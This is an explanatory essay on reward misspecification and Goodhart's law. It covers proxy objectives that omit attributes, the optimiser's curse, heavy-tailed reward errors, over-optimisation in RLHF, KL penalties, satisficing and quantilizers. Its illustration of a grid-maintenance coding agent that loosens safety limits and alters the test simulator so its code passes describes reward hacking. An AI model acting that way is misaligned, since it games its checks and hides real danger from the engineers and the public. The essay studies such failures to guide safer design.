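The designers give the agent a proxy that rises with J of the L attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The agent changes the world continuously from an initial state, passing only through possible states. The proxy eventually reaches its highest possible value or, if it has none, grows without limit.

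The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every neglected attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

This need not be a bad result, since the floor may be an acceptable level. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is bad, which is that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u to people is compact. Compact here means that the set includes its boundary and that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within it. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that leaves something out will eventually drive utility down to u or lower, as long as the floor of some neglected attribute is low enough.

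The proof has three steps:

1. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Call that state s.
2. From s, the agent can take a little from a neglected attribute and give it to one in the proxy, provided that the floor leaves room. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than s.
3. No state worth at least u scores higher than s, so the new state must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the score of s, and from then on it is in states worth less than u.

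If the proxy has no highest value, the agent may raise it unevenly. The guarantee is then weaker, because utility keeps dropping below u but may recover in between. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy and a path on which the agent keeps returning to states with utility of at least u.

Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if U and C are both sums of one term per attribute, each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and approaches zero, and ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some positive number. The agent then keeps spending on attributes that people have nearly enough of, and takes the resources from attributes whose further loss matters more and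 more to them.

### A recommendation system with four attributes

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the best possible state, all four equal 5 and U is 20.

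Revenue is easy to measure and quality is measurable with some effort, so the designers put only these two in the proxy. Suppose that the system starts with both at 1, with diversity and well-being at 7, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the system treats the attributes in each pair alike and uses all its resources, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
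|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Following the incomplete proxy takes the system to the best possible state halfway along this path. But the proxy is only 10 there and can still rise, so the system continues. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy but lowers people's utility by 1.86. In the paper's simulation, utility likewise rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers include.

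Misweighing does less harm here than omission. If the objective includes all four attributes but gives one of them double weight, the system ends with a utility of 18.9, compared with 17.3 if the objective leaves that attribute out. With diminishing returns, an attribute with too little weight still gets some resources because its first few units take little to produce, whereas an attribute with no weight gets none.

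Although the proxy leaves out half of what the designers care about, they still get 71 per cent of the best possible utility. This is far from "arbitrarily low", and lowering the floors would not change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the example meets the conditions of their second theorem, and the set of states is compact. But their model also requires C to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does not rise with an attribute that is below zero. Pushing diversity from 0 to −3 would use 9 units of resources and free none, so the system leaves diversity at zero however low the floor is.

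A small change to the constraint repairs the example. Let an attribute at level x use x² + x units of resources when x is positive and x units when it is negative, so that pushing it further below zero always frees more. With a budget of 120 units, the best state still has all four attributes at 5 and a utility of 20. The result of maximising the proxy now depends on the floor:

| Floor for diversity and well-being | Revenue and quality (each) | Proxy | Utility |
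|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.26 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| −12 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| −50 | 10 | 20 | −80 |
| −320 | 19 | 38 | −602 |

Lowering the floor from −50 to −320 lets the system gain 18 points on the proxy, while people lose 522 points of utility. Their loss can grow without limit as the floor drops further.

Harm can therefore grow without limit only if a neglected quantity can keep getting worse and keeps freeing resources as it does. Many quantities can get only so bad. Once all the greenhouse bees are dead, no more can die, and a feed that shows everyone the same video cannot become less diverse. Pollution or suffering could get worse for much longer, but the agent will make them worse only while it gains by doing so.

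The model also excludes neglected attributes that help the agent. A farming agent whose objective mentions only the harvest will still protect the soil if it needs good soil for next year's crop. C would then fall as the soil improved, but the theorems assume that C never falls when an attribute improves. The theorems therefore apply to attributes that only compete with the proxy, and a designer who can include only a few terms in the objective has most reason to include these attributes.

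Another remedy is to hold the neglected attributes fixed instead of adding terms for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent can keep every neglected attribute at its starting level, a suitable proxy rises only when people's utility rises. But this can also prevent improvement. In the original example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves 2 units of resources for revenue and quality, which already use them. The system can do no harm, but it also can't get from 16 to 20. It must also know what the neglected attributes are to hold them fixed, which was the original difficulty. The paper also proves that designers can gain by updating the proxy as the world changes.

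### When values multiply

The recommendation system kept 71 per cent of the best utility because U was a sum. If U were the product of the four attributes, the best state would have a utility of 5⁴ = 625 and the final state in the first table would have a utility of 0. The way a utility function combines its attributes can therefore matter more than how many of them the designers forget.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. Their benchmark is the "best feasible" future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future with at least half of that value "mostly great". They measure value using gambles, so a future has half the value of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and near-term extinction.

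If a future's value is the product of several factors, one bad factor is enough to spoil an otherwise excellent future. Four factors at 1 and a fifth at 0.4 have an average of 0.88, but their product is 0.4, so the future is not mostly great. If all five factors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their average reaches 0.5 half of the time, while their product reaches 0.5 less than once in a thousand times.

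Forethought's candidates for such factors come from moral philosophy. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people at any one time, with no war and hardly any animal suffering. It then looks for flaws that the inhabitants might not notice:

- Society may stay small when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. If value grows with the number of such lives, it has lost nearly everything.
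- People may own conscious digital beings as they now own software. These beings might greatly outnumber humans and live much worse lives than they could have.
- People may have the wrong theory of well-being. If knowledge, friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a world of machines in constant bliss wastes almost all of its potential. If only conscious experience matters, a world of striving and achievement may be the wasteful one.

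Thoughtful people could make and defend these errors, unlike the error of leaving out a sense of boredom. If the designers' considered view of well-being was mistaken, an agent that faithfully pursued it could still pursue the wrong thing. The error would then be in the intended utility U itself, so comparing U′ with U would not reveal it.

The product model is open to several objections. Some goods can partly make up for others, and to that extent their values add. If we average the five factors instead of multiplying them, the future with one factor at 0.4 keeps 88 per cent of its value. The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably reason carefully about animals too, which makes it more likely that all the factors are high together. Forethought's estimate concerns futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated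 effort to find the best outcome, so it does not rule out that such an effort could succeed.

The choice of benchmark also affects how alarming the result sounds. A civilisation confined to the solar system might have a billionth of the value of one that fills a galaxy, and still be wonderful for everyone in it. The regret is enormous, but few people would call this outcome a catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their view is not intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future, with a 40 per cent chance of extinction, is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who rejects that gamble has a reason to doubt the scale that gives those futures such low scores.

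### How much a designer would have to specify

Another way to judge the difficulty is to measure how much information a safe objective must contain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does this for objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer's true reward r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy that maximises a proxy reward r̂. In the terms used so far, r* is U and r̂ is U′.

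They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- The **contemporary value** V₀ is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The **primordial value** V̄ is the best average result when the agent knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to match the arbitrary preferences of an untrained network.

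A result is catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold V†, which must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2 and at most V₀. Here σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies when the agent maximises an unrelated reward.

The paper illustrates the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid now looks better on both measures but is at risk of a huge blackout. An agent that typed at random would probably do less damage, because it could not write a change that the grid's engineers would accept.

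The main theorem gives the least information that r̂ must carry about r* if the agent's average result is to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, measured in bits. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. The D on the right is the relative entropy between two biased coins, which grows as their chances of landing heads move apart. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

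A simplified case in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each is safe with the same small probability, independently of the others. The designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so one can imagine dividing them at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be reachable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For this choice to be safe on average, the designer must provide enough information to make the top outcome in a typical group safe, which takes D bits. Because the groups are independent, information about one does not help with another, so the designer needs D bits for each group, or D/p in total.

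Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, p is one in a billion, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result. D is then about 4 bits, and the total is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. This is much less than the text used to train a large language model.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger number, millions or billions of terabytes. An outcome for their coding agent is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to write down, and a plan that covers enough contingencies would need millions or billions of these records. But the number of bits the theorem requires depends only on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If half of all possible records were safe, picking out a safe one would take a single bit. It would take a terabyte only if about one record in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were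 safe. That might be true if almost every conceivable record describes a world in chaos, but the theorem does not establish it.

The assumption of independence has an even larger effect, because it means an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. The paper relaxes this assumption in a second theorem, which groups outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across clusters. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. The team argues that 1/p may remain in the millions or billions, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. This is plausible for narrow clusters, but a broad one, such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", might be attainable in almost every environment. In that case 1/p is close to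 1, and the only large difficulty left is rarity.

The theorems also assume that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is desirable. Their most secure conclusion is that if good outcomes are extremely rare, hard to predict from one another and individually hard to reach, no practical amount of instruction makes a fixed objective safe for a perfect maximiser. The theorems do not directly cover systems that stop learning before people use them, since such systems need not be maximising anything.

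### Why less capable agents can be safer

Random behaviour is harmless in the simplified case because the paper assumes that a randomly chosen policy is more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome. It assumes this because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about. Many arrangements of a power grid's parts would leave a city dark for a year, but hardly any random sequence of keystrokes produces one. The assumption would fail for an agent wired directly to a reactor's control rods, except that V₀ refers to the best uninformed policy, which might be to do nothing.

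A capable agent can reach outcomes that random behaviour almost never would, including those that the proxy wrongly scores highest. One possible remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues start with the set of best uninformed policies, all equally likely, and shift probability towards those with high proxy scores. A policy π with an expected proxy score of f(π) gets a probability proportional to e^(λf(π)). At λ = 0 the agent chooses among them uniformly at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always picking the one with the highest score.

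They prove that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero give an average result better than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy equal to η × r* plus random noise, where η is small enough to satisfy the budget. As λ begins to rise from zero, the average result improves at a rate equal to η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough λ above zero gives an average result better than V₀.

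A small step can have a very different effect from a slightly larger one. Suppose half of the starting policies are worth 0.4 and have a proxy score of 0, while almost all the others are worth 0.6 and have a proxy score of 1. One policy in a million is worth 0 but has a proxy score of 10.

| λ | Probability of the worthless policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.54 |
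| 2 | 99.1% | 0.005 |

At λ = 1 the proxy helps a little, but at λ = 2 the agent almost always chooses the worthless policy, so a designer who had tested only λ = 1 would have little warning of the failure. In practice, developers limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or by stopping its training early. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a useful setting exists for some proxy, but does not specify where it is.

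## Random errors in the objective and limits on optimisation

A complete, correctly weighted utility function can still lead an agent to choose badly if its scores are noisy. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus a random error that averages zero. An option can then score highly because it is good or because it has a large positive error. As the agent searches more options, it finds better ones, but also larger errors. How much it loses depends on how common very large errors are and whether they tend to fall on bad options.

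### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions. Their simplest case has three options, each truly worth 0. An analyst estimates each one without bias, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

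The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on a normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest score and j the option with the highest true value.

1. score(i) − value(i) ≥ score(i) − value(j), because j is worth at least as much as i.
2. score(i) − value(j) ≥ score(j) − value(j), because i has the highest score.
3. The right-hand side of step 2 averages zero, because the scores are unbiased and nobody used them to pick j.

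On average, then, the chosen option's score is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ a lot. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original article gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler corrected the figure in 2007 after finding a mistake in their simulation. Disappointment also shrinks when the options share their errors. If one wrong oil price inflates every estimate equally, the ranking stays the same.

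An AI system may compare far more than three options. Suppose it has a million, whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The best option is worth about 4.9. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest is about 4.9 × 1.41 = 6.9. True values and errors have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of any score, and the option with the highest score is worth about 3.4. The agent's regret is therefore about 1.4. It still does far better than a random choice, which is worth 0 on average, and it would do better still with more options, so the curse alone is a reason to distrust the top score but not to stop maximising.

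Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth. In the million-option case, this halves every score, which makes the agent's expectations accurate but leaves its choice the same. The choice changes only if some scores are noisier than others. An option that scores 7 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected value of 1.4, while one that scores 6 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected value of 3. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. An agent that underestimates the noise in part of its objective will keep choosing from that part.

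### Heavy-tailed errors

With the same true values, the errors could instead come from a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average and standard deviation, such as the one with density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). The chance of an error above x is then about 0.21/x³ when x is large, so about one error in 5,000 is above 10, compared with practically none under the bell curve.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
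|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 10 suggests a lower true value than a score of 3 does. A score of 6 could come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 6. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the first combination is thousands of times as likely as the second. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, the second is between six and seven times as likely as the first.

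An agent that picks the top score from a thousand options now gets an expected true value of about 0.6. With a million options, the top score is typically around 67, but the expected true value falls to 0.06, which is almost as bad as choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Let V be the true value and X the error, and suppose that the agent accepts only options with V + X of at least t. If V and X are independent, then as t rises:

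- The expected true value falls back to the overall average if X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail.
- The expected true value grows without limit if V has no upper limit and the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does.

Exponential errors lie between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors are exponential with an average of 0.1, the expected true value rises to about 0.9 and stays there however selective the agent becomes. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further optimisation neither helps nor harms.

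Under their strong Goodhart's law, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the top options. This happens if the errors follow a power law, with tails that shrink like a power of x. For the heavy-tailed errors in the table, errors above a large x average about 1.5x. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to score at least 10, and options worth 0 that reach this threshold score about 15 on average. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, and options worth 1 that reach the threshold score about 14.5 on average. Among options that score at least 10, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

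If both the true values and the errors follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. If the true values have the thicker tail, a huge score is good evidence of a high true value, and maximising the score works very well. This might apply to a search for start-up companies or scientific discoveries, where a few successes are worth more than all the rest.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails. If the score and the true value have a correlation of ρ, they suggest accepting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. At a correlation of 0.99, that means accepting at least the top 14 per cent, and accepting only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is much too strict for normally distributed errors. In the million-option case, the correlation was only 0.71, and picking the single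 highest score still worked well. A correlation measured on typical options contains little information about the tails, so a designer can't use it to determine which case applies.

### When errors depend on the true value

These theorems assume independence, which means that bad options are no more likely than good ones to have large errors. In practice, bad options are often more likely to have them. Fraudsters, for example, design bad investments so that people will overestimate their value.

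Optimisation can be harmful even with normal errors if the error depends on the true value. For example, if the true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the score tends to overestimate bad options and underestimate good ones. The expected true value at a score of s is then −s/4, so an option that scores 4 is worth −1 on average. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) rule this out by assuming that the error varies less than the true value. They prove that the true value then keeps rising with the score, whatever the correlation between true value and error.

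A tester would soon notice a score that goes down as options get better. Kwa and colleagues give an example that is harder to detect. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Options worth between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other options are scored exactly. The scores are unbiased at every true value, and their overall correlation with true value is about 0.5. Yet almost every option with a very high score is an ordinary one with a large positive error, because excellent options are much rarer. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the options above it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the noisy options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops producing much better options, even though true values have no upper limit.

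El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when an objective contains random errors, the true value of the options an agent picks can fall without limit as the agent becomes more selective. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every true value, but their tails get thicker as the options get worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which errors with lighter tails do more harm. The true value is never below 0, and large errors occur mostly when it is close to 0. When the agent accepts only options that score above 10, the expected true value is about 0.01 if the density of the errors shrinks like 1/x³ and about 0.001 if it shrinks like 1/x⁴. With the lighter tail, an option has much chance of a large error only if its true value is even closer to 0. To predict the harm, a designer therefore has to know which options have large errors as well as how common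 those errors are.

### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Developers of language models encounter this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved a model from the base model. If the base model gives answer y with probability Q(y) and the trained model gives it with probability P(y), the divergence is the sum over all answers of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)), in units called nats. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the trained model always gives one answer that the base model gives once in a million times, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats.

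In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences. The gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines under direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

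Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. If the developers have M comparisons and allow a divergence of K nats, then

average gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The divergence limit follows from an inequality in information theory, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K). At 13.8 nats the limit is 5.3 standard deviations, a little more than the true value of the best of a million options, which is 4.9. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developers know nothing about the other possible answers, so choosing one of them gains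 nothing on average.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit on the gain only slightly. With p at 1 per cent, the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 4.7 with ten times as many. The theory also suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM), since a larger one can't help and increases the risk of over-optimisation.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected up to 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance, including when they added noise to the preferences. This is good evidence for the formula's shape when an AI model stands in for people, but it doesn't show that human preferences, or rewards for long real-world tasks, have the same kind of errors.

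Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails directly. They scored 30,000 random strings with two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and used the medium one to score 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though the medium model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The team then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would diverge by about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models on short texts, but the tests measured the tails of the reward rather than of the error, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many for any search to cover.

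These light tails are puzzling because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't make the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. Training for a high error may produce features that people dislike. For example, padding an answer to twice its useful length can raise its score while making it worse.

### Reward errors that help learning

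An error in the utility function can benefit a system that learns by small steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves this for policy gradient, the standard way to train a language model on rewards. A perfect maximiser can never gain from such an error, since it already gets the best result with the correct function.

In the simplest version of the model, each step changes an output's log-probability, up to a shift shared by all outputs, at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. The advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and every other output has a reward of −1. The push towards the mediocre output is then about 890 times as strong as the push towards the best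 one. The learner becomes almost certain to produce the mediocre output, and learning almost stops because the average reward is then nearly 0.8.

If the designers wrongly give the mediocre output a reward of −1, this trap disappears and the learner moves towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt.

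The same pattern appeared in a real language model trained to meet two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half the reward for meeting either one could leave the model meeting only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it to meet both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both reward schemes usually worked.

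Some errors also make little difference. If a wrong reward is below the current average, the learner moves away from that output, which usually does no harm unless the output was really the best one. Shang and colleagues used this to adjust the usual test of reward models, which counts how often a model ranks two answers correctly. The adjusted test usually predicted better which of 13 reward models would train a language model best, but the correlation was still below 0.4. A list of a reward model's mistakes can't fully predict their effect, because the effect depends on what the learner already does.

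### Penalties for leaving the base model

Over-optimisation gets worse as the model moves away from its starting point, so developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from that starting point. This works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

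The penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose that the rewards of the base model's answers follow the heavy-tailed distribution in the table. If a model gave answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaved like the base model, its average reward would rise by about 15, but its divergence from the base model would be only 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed rewards, the same rise would require a divergence of more than 110 nats. Extreme answers add little to the divergence because it depends on the logarithm of how much more common they become. Unless the rare answers are disastrous, the true value hardly changes, since the model almost always behaves as it did before.

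Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy exists for every heavy-tailed reward, however high the average reward and however small the divergence must be. Training will not necessarily find it. If the reward has no cap, they think it more likely that both reward and divergence grow, in which case the true value could grow too. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to keep the divergence at a fixed target. In those systems, making rare bad answers more extreme raises the average reward without increasing the divergence, while making ordinary answers better uses some of the allowed divergence.

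Capping the reward removes the tail, but it also makes good and superb outcomes score the same. A trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a modest profit or loss has no reason to prefer a modest loss to a ruinous one. A cap is safe only where the designers care little about differences beyond it.

### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the true reward starts to fall, an approach that results on improbable outputs partly support. Shang and colleagues prove that if the reward is wrong only for a set of outputs that the initial model rarely produces, training follows almost the same path as it would with correct rewards. However, the guarantee holds only if the set's initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that hardly matters early in training could dominate later.

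Early stopping requires developers to know when to stop, and they can't judge this from the proxy reward because it keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. They need an independent measure, such as fresh human ratings. If they use those ratings to choose among many stopping points, they are optimising for the ratings too, and the optimiser's curse applies to them.

The true reward may also have no peak to stop at. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues found four possible patterns for methods that select among a finished model's answers: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. It rises throughout if the proxy's only error is to add the same constant to every score, so stopping early forgoes further gains. In the example with a covariance of −1.5, the true value falls from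 the start, so even a little optimisation does harm. If the true reward falls before it rises, developers who stop at the first decline miss the later gain.

### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option whose score is good enough. In the heavy-tailed example, an agent that picks at random among options that score at least 3 gets an expected true value of 1.3, about twenty times what the maximiser gets when choosing from a million options.

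This advantage depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 60, the expected true value is 0.05, because nearly all the options that pass have huge errors. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies to any threshold rule of this kind, so raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average. A designer can easily set the threshold too high by asking for a result that no honest plan can achieve. For example, if no legal method can meet a factory's target, a satisficer will choose an illegal one.

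The definition of a satisficer also doesn't specify which acceptable option the agent takes, so it could choose the highest-scoring plan or build a second agent that maximises the same utility function. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises this as an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. The random choice in the heavy-tailed example avoided this problem only because most of the options were harmless.

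### Quantilizers

The announcement introduced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, for an agent called a quantilizer, which chooses at random by definition. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution D over actions, such as how often a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to D. When q is 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser.

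Deriving the safety guarantee takes three steps. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a, which the utility function may ignore.

1. The top fraction has a total probability of q under D. The quantilizer scales this up to 1, so it takes any action with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.)
2. Multiplying by the cost and adding over all actions gives ΣQ(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × ΣD(a)c(a).
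3. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting according to D.

The proof requires no assumption about the size or tails of the errors in the utility function, or about how they depend on true value. In the earlier example, one of a million outcomes is worthless but gets the highest score. With q at 1 per cent and all outcomes equally likely under D, a quantilizer picks at random from the top 10,000, so it picks the worthless one once in 10,000 draws on average. If the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average true value of its picks is about 9.95.

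Quantilizing loses some true value when the errors are mild. This table shows the expected true value of the agent's choice from a million options, with the normal and heavy-tailed errors used earlier.

| How the agent chooses | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
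| The highest score | 3.4 | 0.06 |

A designer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect might reasonably accept 1.9 instead of 3.4 to avoid the risk of 0.06.

A quantilizer also has a limited KL divergence from D, of at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for the top 1 per cent. But the guarantee comes from a stricter limit, which caps how much more common any single action can become. A 1 per cent quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times as common, whereas the model that gained 15 extra points of reward with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats made its extreme answers almost 50 trillion times as common. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy under such a limit. The essay *When to use quantilization* explains that this is because an agent gets the most utility by raising its highest-scoring actions to the maximum allowed probability until it has no probability left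 to assign.

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision. If an agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the factors multiply, and a sequence of n steps can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under D. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular steps, each of which a person takes 1 per cent of the time. Under D, the whole plan has probability 10⁻²⁰. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 1 per cent, and scores those ten steps highest, carries out the plan every time.

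If the agent instead quantilizes over complete plans, the factor stays at 1/q, but the agent can do no better than the top fraction of plans a person might produce. The factor also stays at 1/q if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps, because the harms then add up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops this case and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. The assumption excludes harm that builds up through a series of innocent-looking actions.

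Repetition also matters when the choices are unrelated. In the million-outcome example, 10,000 draws by the quantilizer have a 63 per cent chance of including the worthless outcome at least once, compared with 1 per cent for the same number of draws from D. Where one bad outcome is irreversible, the designers have to choose q based on the risk across all the choices the agent will make.

The guarantee also depends on how safe D is. If people cause a catastrophe in one action out of a million, a quantilizer with q set to one in a million may cause one every time. A designer who wants results far better than a person's needs a small q, and therefore an extremely safe D. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such a distribution would come from, and warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. In the table, the heavy-tailed column declines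 between the top 10 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent, while the scores the agent can see keep rising.

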